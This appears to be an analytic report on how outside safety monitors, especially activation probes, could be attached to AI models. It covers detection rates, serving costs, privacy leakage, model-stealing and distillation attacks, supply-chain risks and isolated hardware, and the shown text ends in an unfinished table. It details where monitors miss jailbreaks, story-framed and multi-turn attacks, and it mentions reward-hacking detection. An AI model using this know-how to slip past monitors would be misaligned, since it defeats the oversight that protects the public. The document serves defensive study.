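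The customer's interests differ from the public's when the harm falls on someone else. If a company uses an agent to break into a competitor's computers, it has no reason to want its monitor to intervene. Even an honest customer can exempt some employees from Anthropic's checks, inspect only a fraction of requests or switch the monitor off. These options make a new monitor easier to introduce, but they also make the public's protection depend on the customer's choices.

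The developer also controls what the monitor receives. Anthropic's hooks don't cover the model calls behind some features that it runs for customers, such as automated security scans and code reviews. Customers see the results of this work, but their monitors can't check the steps. People with personal Claude or ChatGPT accounts can't use the inference hooks or the compliance exports, because both companies reserve them for organisations.

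## Experiments on monitors that read a model's activations

Outsiders have no access to closed models' activations. How much they lose depends on how much harm monitors can detect from activations but not from text, and on whether a busy AI service can provide activations without slowing down. Developers have published experiments on both questions, mostly using probes they built for their own models.

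### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because people defending a network can ask much the same questions as people attacking it. The training data included harmful and harmless examples of both short prompts and conversations of several turns. The tests added kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Some averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among whole software projects. Others used known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, or attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. As a baseline, the researchers instructed ordinary Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

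| Test | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
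| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

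The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its token scores. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and the other 900,000 tokens each score −1. The average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 10. But a very long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of such runs, and one high score by chance is enough to cause a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

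The selected probe came close to Flash's accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is cheaper than Flash and had a weighted error of 3.7%. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many attacks framed as stories or spread over several turns. A persistent attacker can get past both, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

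### A cheap probe backed by a costlier classifier

An operator can use these different strengths by connecting the two monitors in a cascade. The operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score, for example 0.2 and 0.9. The system lets a request through if it scores below 0.2 and flags it if it scores above 0.9. Requests that score in between go to a language model, whose classification is final.

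In Google's tests, a cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best results came from sending about 8% of requests to Flash, which would be 800,000 a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. Sending more than this raised the error, presumably because Flash's result then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The margins of error are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

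Anthropic tested probes as a first stage of monitoring in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. A detector made by fine-tuning the model's final layer outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's later production system. The first stage is a linear probe, and the second combines a probe with a separately trained text classifier. The probes appeared to pick up signals that the text classifier missed, so the combination could resist attacks better than either alone. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

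An outside monitor could serve as the second stage of a cascade. The developer would run its own probe on every request and send only the doubtful cases to the outside classifier, which would receive a small part of users' data. But the outside classifier could never correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the probe gives very low scores to 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests, even a perfect second stage catches at most 90. The developer could also send the outside classifier a random 1% of the requests that the probe passed, but this daily sample of almost 100,000 requests would include a missed attack only about once every ten days. An outside monitor meant as a check on the developer's probe therefore needs to read all the traffic, or at least to choose for itself which requests it reads.

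Another way to combine text and activations is to add a question to the text, such as whether the text asks for something dangerous, and have a probe read the resulting activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this "prompted probing" to operators who have the compute for it, because it needs fewer training examples and works well on new kinds of data. An outside monitor couldn't do this through a read-only hook, because someone must run the model on the added question.

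### A probe for long agent sessions

Google's study covered only what users send. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) also covers what the model does in response. Its authors work at Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam. Their probe reads the 5,120 activations that enter one of Beam's layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers. Each score therefore reflects the conversation so far as well as the latest token.

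The training set contained about 52,000 conversations. Some came from real use and some from outside suppliers, and an automated attacker generated the rest by trying to get AI agents to do harmful things. A language model divided the conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then labeled each passage harmful or harmless by working through a series of policy questions, which produced more than a million labels.

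The researchers compared the probe with several language models that read the text. The best of these was Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set.

| Share flagged | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions | 94.1% | 92.6% |
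| Harmless sessions | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another collection | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful passages, though the two monitors were almost equal at identifying which sessions contained harm. Finding the passages matters for a blocking monitor, which has to act at the right moment. In one test session, a user told an agent to overwrite a company's billing records and described this as routine cleanup after a departure. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe was also better at identifying harmful sessions, by 80% to 65%.

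Most of the probe's false alarms on passages came from sessions that also contained something harmful, and on inspection many of those passages seemed harmful after all. In entirely harmless sessions, the probe flagged only 0.8% of passages. On single requests, which have no long history to follow, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's lead comes from using activations. The probe was trained on a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that was given written instructions. The test labels also came from the same process as the training labels, so the probe could have learned the quirks of that process. A text classifier trained on the same passages would be a fairer comparison, but it would need far more compute to run than the probe if it were close to Kimi K3's size. The probe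 needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, and Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion for each new token it reads.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on Beam by an automated agent from Gray Swan, a security company. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 had succeeded. The probe flagged 1,171 of these before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. Blocking them would have cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not look for ways around it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

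The most important result for outside monitor makers may be that a probe trained only on the automated attacker's conversations did worse on data from real use and suppliers. It scored 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe trained on a similar number of passages from all the sources scored 0.84. An outside firm without records of real use would be in much the same position as the software companies that had no scans of real luggage.

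Outsiders can build probes if they can run the model themselves. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has built probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score instead of doing its task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that these probes work in real time and at scale. Alfano and colleagues also cite Goodfire's cyber monitors for the open-weight model Kimi K3.

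### Capturing activations on a busy server

In a research laboratory, a hook can interrupt the model at a chosen layer, run a few lines of Python and copy out the activations. Software that serves many users gets much of its speed from avoiding such interruptions. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains the main obstacles.

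Batching complicates exporting activations because it mixes different users' rows in each block. Compiled code is another obstacle. Before the service starts, a compiler merges many small steps into larger ones, so some intermediate numbers never reach the graphics processor's (GPU's) main memory, where a hook could copy them. The serving software also records the whole sequence of GPU operations as a "CUDA graph" and replays it for each token with hardly any help from the ordinary processor (CPU). Python code runs on the CPU, so a Python hook either doesn't run during a replay or forces the software back into a slower mode. Activations waiting for export also take up GPU memory that the service needs for users' conversations.

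Yu and colleagues measured the delay when a hook isn't designed to avoid these problems. They tested the first version of vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in for the serving program vLLM, copying activations from every layer to the CPU's memory. Even at one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in.

Their own system, DMI-Lib, makes the capture part of the recorded sequence. When the model reaches a capture point, the GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory and continues running the model. A separate program on the CPU collects the copies in the background, then matches them to requests and token positions. Capturing activations this way added 0.4% to 6.8% to the time needed to process stored batches of requests, and about 6% on average in a live service under moderate load. It also left slightly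 less memory for users' requests, so one GPU could handle 116 at once instead of 124.

In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a new version of IBM's plug-in that also builds activation capture into the CUDA graph. In one example, a probe reads an agent's activations before its next step and estimates the risk that instructions hidden in a tool's output have hijacked the agent. They describe the slowdown as small but give no figure.

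Undercurrent, the library with the configuration file described earlier, uses Python hooks, so it runs vLLM without CUDA graphs. Khatri ran GPT-2 on a laptop and found no slowdown beyond normal variation. Eight small blocking probes together took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model needed. A GPU produces tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token.

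Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on a GPU to avoid exporting activations. They tested it with Beam on four GPUs and held back each token until its score arrived, so the monitor could block it.

| Software | How it captures activations | Keeps CUDA graphs | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Python hooks copy selected rows to the CPU | No | Within normal variation on a laptop; no GPU test |
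| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Capture step inside the CUDA graph | Yes | None published |
| DMI-Lib | Copy within the GPU, then export in the background | Yes | 0.4–6.8% on stored batches; about 6% live |
| Reflection AI's probe | Probe runs on one of the model's GPUs | Yes, while generating | 4.8% less output with 64 users |
| Reflection AI's probe | Probe runs on an extra GPU | Yes, while generating | 0.6% less output with 64 users, but a fifth GPU |

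The shared arrangement also raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Users might notice the added delay in a spoken conversation, but probably not in an hour-long agent task.

These results suggest that a developer can read activations while serving a model with an overhead of only a few per cent, as long as it doesn't capture too much. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 of their capture points for a task that only read prompts, the task took roughly seven to eight times as long, because the GPU produced data faster than its connection to the CPU could carry it. Capturing activations from only some users' requests cut the extra time in one test from 692% to 56%, but a monitor can't catch anything in the skipped requests.

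Capture can also alter the model's output slightly. If a hook sits between steps that the compiler would have merged, the software has to round and store the intermediate values, which can then differ from the ones the model would otherwise have used. Most of the positions that Yu and colleagues checked, including the main activations that probes usually read, left the output exactly the same. A developer would have good reason to offer outsiders a short list of tested positions instead of letting them put hooks anywhere.

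### Moving the activations or moving the probe

Suppose a model has activation vectors of 8,192 numbers and stores each number in two bytes. One layer then produces 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 kilobytes, per token. If the service processes 100,000 tokens a second, the volume is

16,384 bytes × 100,000 per second ≈ 1.6 gigabytes per second

for that one layer, or about 140 terabytes a day. If the model had 80 layers and the monitor wanted them all, the rate would be about 131 gigabytes a second. The text itself, at roughly four bytes per token, comes to only 0.4 megabytes a second.

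Activations from a single layer are manageable inside a data centre. Goodfire reports in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another large open-weight model. If each were a vector of the size above, the collection would take up about 49 terabytes. It would be far harder to justify streaming this much data over the internet to an outside company, all day and for each monitor a customer chose. The distance would also add a delay, which would make a blocking monitor too slow if it occurred at every token.

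The alternative is for the developer to run the probe beside the model and export only its scores. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, which take up 0.7 megabytes at two bytes each. With one two-byte score per token, 100,000 tokens a second would produce 0.2 megabytes of scores a second, 8,192 times less data than the activations. Exporting only the scores above a threshold would reduce this much further. The activations would stay in the data centre, which would also limit what outsiders could learn from them about users and the model.

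In return, the outside organisation would give up the ability to search the activations for signs of harm that its probe wasn't built to find, and it would have to trust the developer to run the probe unchanged on all the traffic. It could partly test this by sending the service prompts whose scores it already knew, but a developer that recognised the test prompts could treat them differently.

Exporting scores doesn't solve the problem of training the probe either. Reflection AI's training conversations contain about 2.1 billion tokens, so their activations from one layer would take up about 22 terabytes. An outsider could instead send its labelled text, which is thousands of times smaller than the activations, and have the developer compute the activations and train the probe in the developer's data centre. This would reveal the outsider's examples to the company it is meant to check, unless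 a third party ran the training.

### Why a probe works on only one model

Unlike a text classifier, a probe works only on the model it was trained on. A model's training starts from random numbers, so two models can learn the same concept and represent it in different directions. The activation vectors often differ in length too, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 5,120 in Beam.

A probe also depends on the layer it reads. When Alfano and colleagues tried six probe designs on three of Beam's layers, three designs worked best on one layer and three on another. IBM's example configuration for detecting hijacked prompts specifies individual attention heads, small components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. It lists 41 of them by their numbers in one version of IBM's Granite model. In another model, the same numbers would refer to heads that do something else.

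Little published evidence shows whether a probe keeps working after the model it was trained on is updated. Khatri warns that new model versions, and even new prompt templates, can make a probe less accurate, but gives no measurements. Alfano and colleagues trained and tested their probe on a single version of Beam. A small update might leave most of the relevant directions in place, but an operator would be unwise to assume this until someone measures it, because an outdated probe still returns scores that look normal.

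The labelled text can be reused for a new model. Some of the conversations in Reflection AI's training set came from other models, and the researchers ran them through Beam to get its activations. A probe trained only on conversations from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.90 on Beam's own conversations, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on Beam's. A monitor maker with a good set of examples could therefore produce a probe for each new model without collecting the examples again. At 100,000 tokens a second, running 2.1 billion tokens through a new model would take about six hours. The maker would need access to the model before release to have the probe ready on the first day.

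An outsider that can't get this access could run a closed model's text through an open-weight model and read the open model's activations. This would work with any company's model, but it is a text monitor with an unusual classifier. It would reveal nothing about what the closed model computed but did not output, and it would lose the probe's compute savings because someone has to run the second model.

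### What a standard could settle

A standard for activations would first have to define which numbers the monitor receives. Khatri reports that in vLLM's version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, each layer returns two sets of numbers, and the activations that most probes use are the sum of the two. A hook that took only the first set would run without an error but give the probe the wrong data. To guard against this, Khatri runs the same small models in two serving programs and requires the captured activations to agree to within 0.1%. A standard could include a similar test, which a developer would repeat after each change to its serving software.

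A standard could also specify timing. A monitor meant to block output needs its data early enough to do so, and the operator has to know how soon a verdict takes effect. With vLLM, a request usually produces at least one more token after a probe signals it to stop. Some uses need stricter ordering. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system for tools that work with a model's activations, gives the example of software that reads one layer and, depending on the result, changes a later layer while the model is still processing the same token. A standard for safety monitors could allow only reading, which would be simpler and less risky.

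Each vector would also need labels giving the request, the token's position, the exact version of the model, and whether the text came from the user, the model or a tool. The source of the text affects accuracy because Reflection AI's monitor uses different thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses. The version label would let a monitor reject vectors from a model it wasn't trained on. Probes could carry matching labels. Undercurrent's training example already saves each probe with a small file that records the layer, activation type and token position it needs.

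No standard could make activation values mean the same thing in different models. A standard also couldn't keep their meaning fixed within one company's model, because it can change when the developer makes an ordinary update or trains the model against the probe. At most, a standard could require developers to announce new versions in advance and give monitor makers time to retrain and test their probes on each one.

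## What an open interface can leak or break

An outside monitor that receives a model's activations can often reconstruct users' prompts from them. A hook can also reveal details of the model, and it makes the service depend on a supplier that attackers might hack or whose software might fail.

### Prompts recovered from activations

A language model's activations retain enough information to recover the prompt, even though they look like meaningless numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector, even at the last token alone. The proof covers models of the standard design whose training starts from random numbers, as it normally does. The paper also compares the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two alike.

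A unique vector reveals a prompt only to someone who can find the matching text. The researchers wrote a program that finds it from the model's weights and the vectors for every token at one layer. The program recovered every token of 100 short prompts to the smallest GPT-2, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered ten-token prompts to two larger models without error, taking roughly two minutes per prompt for one model and nine for the other.

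The program can't work from the last vector alone, a problem the researchers left to future work. A developer could therefore lower the risk by sending a monitor only one vector per prompt, though the monitor would have less information. In a small trial with GPT-2, Khatri trained probes to recognise toxic comments from the last token's vector. The probes classified 74% to 78% of the test comments correctly, depending on the layer.

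Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied the most relevant case here, in which a safety auditor with permission to read activations secretly stores them. They measured success with an F1 score, which is 100 when the recovered text has all the right tokens and no wrong ones. They recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a Llama 3 model's middle-layer activations with a score of about 87. In another prompt, describing a family dispute, many of the errors were near misses, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

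Those results required the model's weights, which the maker of a monitor for a closed model wouldn't have. An auditor without the weights still scored about 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, but needed similar text to practise on and largely failed on programming questions.

Some models compress the conversation into a running memory instead of keeping data on every token, but they may not be any safer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that even partial, noisy readings of this memory revealed private facts and personal attributes.

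Dong and colleagues also tried to protect the activations by rounding them, deleting some at random or adding noise. These measures either left the prompt recoverable or ruined the model. With 70% of the values deleted, the model did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, yet the recovered text still resembled the original. In these tests, the model itself had to run on the damaged activations. A developer could instead add noise only to the copy it sends to the monitor, which would leave the model unharmed but make the monitor less accurate. Dong and colleagues didn't measure that trade-off.

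Nikolaou and colleagues argue that any system that stores or transmits activations should meet the same data-protection obligations as one that handles prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, likewise conclude that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. A developer therefore can't offer activations as a private alternative to text, and would need rules on who may store them, where and for how long. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, logs the size and type of each set of activations but not the values.

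### What outsiders have learned about closed models

In early 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and raise or lower the probability of tokens they chose. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these two features together to recover the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in a mathematically equivalent form. They did this for less than $20, with OpenAI's permission. They also learned that the models' activation vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

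For less than $200, the researchers found the length of the internal vectors in the newer gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the number and asked them not to publish it. The researchers estimated that extracting the model's final layer would cost less than $2,000, but they didn't try.

One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extract the rest. Still, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper lists several possible defences, all with drawbacks for customers. A company can stop customers from adjusting probabilities, but some use this to control the format of a reply. A milder defence is to forbid adjusting probabilities and viewing them in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

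An activation hook would reveal the length of the model's activation vectors in its first message, since anyone receiving it could count the numbers. A developer could hide the length by compressing each vector first, much as Reflection AI's probe reduces 5,120 activations to 64 numbers. But the developer would then choose what information to keep, and an outside monitor could find only the harms that were still detectable in the compressed vectors.

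Next-token probabilities can also expose prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) recovered hidden prompts from them, in one case raising the exact recovery rate from 17% to 60%. An interface that gives monitors these probabilities instead of activations therefore still puts private text at risk.

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without knowing its internals by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but rivals can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax,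 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Reasoning text is especially valuable to anyone copying a model because it records how the model works through a problem. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort that began in early July 2026. The people behind it manipulated the model through ordinary conversations, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

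Developers have since made this much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

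These defences protect the connection between the model and its users. An outside monitor that received hidden reasoning would get the same material without tricking anyone, which helps explain why Anthropic leaves Claude's reasoning out of its inference hooks. Stored conversations are also a target. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls the purchase of conversations from third parties an "elusive vector". On a service with 10 million requests a day, a monitor that read everything would receive more exchanges in two days than the three companies collected through all their fake accounts. Unless the monitor's maker chose not to keep those records, it would have to protect them from theft and resist the temptation to sell them.

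### When attackers reach the supplier

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that many companies use as a gateway to AI models. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. The malicious versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that programs use to connect to AI services, and sent them to the attackers' server.

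The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses (Willison, 2026). HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying which version to use. When attackers tampered with Trivy, the build system ran the tampered copy, which stole the credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

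The malicious versions were available for only about 45 minutes, but the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500, with 434,000 software pipelines (automated systems that build and test programs). Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that people discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed their computers. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

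LiteLLM was a good target for attackers because it handles an organisation's keys to all its AI services. An outside monitor would be one too, because it handles prompts and can block requests. Attackers who controlled the monitor could also make it approve their own requests, and it would still seem to the operator to be working normally.

How much damage attackers could do depends on where the monitor runs. Microsoft's and Anthropic's hooks send data to the supplier's server and get a verdict back. Attackers who took over that server could read the data and return false verdicts, but they would have no code running on the AI developer's machines. If the monitor runs in the developer's data centre, users' data can stay there, but the developer has to run the supplier's code. If that code were malicious, it could steal keys, as the malicious code in LiteLLM did, unless the developer isolated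 it from the rest of the system and from the internet.

For a simple probe, the developer doesn't need to run the supplier's code. A linear probe is just a list of weights, so the supplier can send those in a file and the developer can do the calculation with its own software. But outsiders could then use only the probe designs that the developer's software supported.

For anything more complex, the developer can lock the version it uses, check that the published program matches the source code, and test each update before installing it. These precautions all delay updates, and quick updates are one of the main reasons to want outside monitors.

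### The CrowdStrike outage

Honest suppliers make mistakes too. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers around the world, according to The Stack's *Microsoft to nudge EDR out of the kernel*. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* reports that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly.

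One supplier's mistake could do this because CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Security companies like to run their products there because they can observe almost everything on the computer and are hard for malware to switch off. But a crash in the kernel takes down the whole machine, whereas Windows can close an ordinary application that crashes and keep running.

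Microsoft kept Windows open to outside security products when it could have shut them out. It met with their makers and announced that it would build a way for the products to work outside the kernel, as SecurityWeek's *Post-CrowdStrike Fallout* reported. In June 2025 it said selected partners would get a private preview in July. Under the new arrangement, their products run in "user mode", like ordinary applications, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Microsoft also prepared a faster way to recover machines after a failure.

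AI developers could separate monitors from models in a similar way. A probe that runs inside the program serving the model is much like CrowdStrike's software in the kernel, since a serious fault could stop the service for everyone. DMI-Lib, which copies activations out for a separate program to collect, is closer to software in user mode. If a monitor connected to that separate program crashed, the model could keep running, and the operator's rule for missing verdicts would determine what happened to each request.

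Separation doesn't help when a monitor keeps running but gives bad verdicts. A faulty update that made a blocking monitor flag every request would still stop the service. The usual protection is to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the eight million computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed, and CrowdStrike could have withdrawn the update before it reached the rest. An operator can likewise try a new version of a monitor on a small part of its traffic, or let it give verdicts without blocking anything.

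Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the Windows case, because it sells its own security software and now sets the terms on which competitors connect. John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, said in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* that he could see less need for outside security products if Microsoft's own were powerful enough. He also welcomed the protection of the kernel. An AI developer that moved outside monitors to a slower, safer connection while keeping its own probes next to the model would gain a similar advantage, even if it had good safety reasons for the change.

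### Two companies with secrets

The developer wants to hide its model from the monitor's maker, and the maker wants to hide its detector from the developer. Competitors could copy a stolen detector and attackers could practise against it, which are the same reasons the makers of airport scanning algorithms have for secrecy.

If the maker gives its probe to the developer to run, the developer could copy the weights or pass them on. Keeping the probe on the maker's own servers doesn't necessarily protect it either. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so a developer that has the activations and gets exact scores back can solve for the weights and the constant. For a model with vectors of 5,120 numbers, this generally takes 5,121 tokens, which a busy service processes in a fraction of a second. Returning only "flag" or "no flag" reveals much less per token,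 but the developer then can't set its own threshold or tell a borderline case from an obvious one.

The two companies could give both secrets to a third party they trust, or they could use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys the operator never has, and it encrypts data moving between chips. It also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software loaded at launch, which anyone can check against the chip makers' signatures.

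For a monitor, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. The developer and the monitor's maker agree on a program that runs the model and a probe and releases only the model's replies and the probe's flags. Both inspect its code.
2. The hardware loads the program and produces the attestation.
3. Each company checks that the attestation matches the program it inspected, and then sends its secret, the model's weights or the probe's, in encrypted form.
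4. The program reads users' prompts, runs the probe on the activations and sends out the flags. The activations never leave the protected area.

This would also address one of the main objections to running a probe on the developer's servers, which is that the developer could secretly change it. An altered program would produce a different attestation.

### What isolated hardware costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, ran the same models on the same machines with and without the protection. With well-configured software, the protection reduced the amount of text a service could produce by about 1 to 3%. With standard software, the loss could reach 30 to 40%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8% on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips. The loss shrank when the chips handled longer requests or more requests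 at once.

A monitor could add to these delays, depending on how it gets its activations. Most of the avoidable delay comes from instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU, because each one must pass through an encrypted channel. CUDA graphs remove most of these instructions by letting the GPU replay recorded sequences by itself. In Asad and Grunseid's simulation of a model producing text, turning on the protection made each step take 4% longer with CUDA graphs and 2.4 times as long without them. DMI-Lib, which keeps CUDA graphs, would therefore suit isolated hardware much better than Undercurrent, which runs vLLM without them.

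Copying activations off the GPU is also slower, because the hardware must encrypt them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. In the earlier example of a service that processes 100,000 tokens a second, one layer's activations come to 1.6 gigabytes a second, which a single GPU could send. All 80 layers come to 131 gigabytes a second, which exceeds what eight GPUs could send together. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found CPU-GPU transfers to be an important source of delay. Running the probe on the GPU and sending out only its results is therefore the most efficient arrangement.

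### What isolated hardware can't prove

Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works and say they didn't test it against an attacker, so the speed measurements don't show that it does. Both companies would have to trust Intel and NVIDIA. The monitor's maker would have a particular reason to worry about physical attacks, because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, has the machine in its own building. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* found that information from private prompts also reached observers who measured a chip's power use, so encrypted memory may not be enough against someone with physical access to the machine.

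An attestation also applies only to the machine that produced it. The developer could run the agreed program on some servers and send its most sensitive traffic to others with no outside monitor. The monitor's maker would need other evidence that the monitor covered all traffic, such as a way for users to check that their requests went to a server running the agreed program.

Isolation also makes faults harder to investigate. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA's protected mode disables detailed timing and performance tracing because these tools could leak protected data. Engineers trying to find out why a monitor had slowed the service would have less information than usual.

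Homomorphic encryption wouldn't require trust in the hardware, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Dong and colleagues consider it far too slow for language models at present, and they recommend isolated hardware as a defence companies can use now.

### Scores, vetting and limits on requests

Returning only scores keeps prompts and activations inside the developer's systems, but scores can still reveal private information if the outside maker chooses what the probe measures. Probes for illness, political opinions and cyberattacks are all lists of weights, and nobody can tell them apart by looking. Khatri's documentation discourages using probes to infer sensitive personal traits, but people can ignore this advice. The developer could run the probe on sample texts to find out what it responds to, but this would be harder if the maker kept the probe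 secret inside isolated hardware.

Vetting the makers of monitors would keep out some impostors. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most. A programme for outside monitors would attract applications from the same kinds of organisation, so it would need stricter checks than an ordinary account. But vetting does little against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where the supplier was genuine.

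Limits on the number of requests are better suited to users than to monitors. Carlini and colleagues considered a limit as a defence against model theft, but noted that the company would have to track requests across all its accounts, which creates its own privacy risks. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A monitor meant to check every request can't do so if a limit lets it see only some of them. Limits are more useful for protecting the detector, by restricting how often one customer can submit slight variations of a blocked request.

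| Design | What the developer must trust | What the monitor's maker must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
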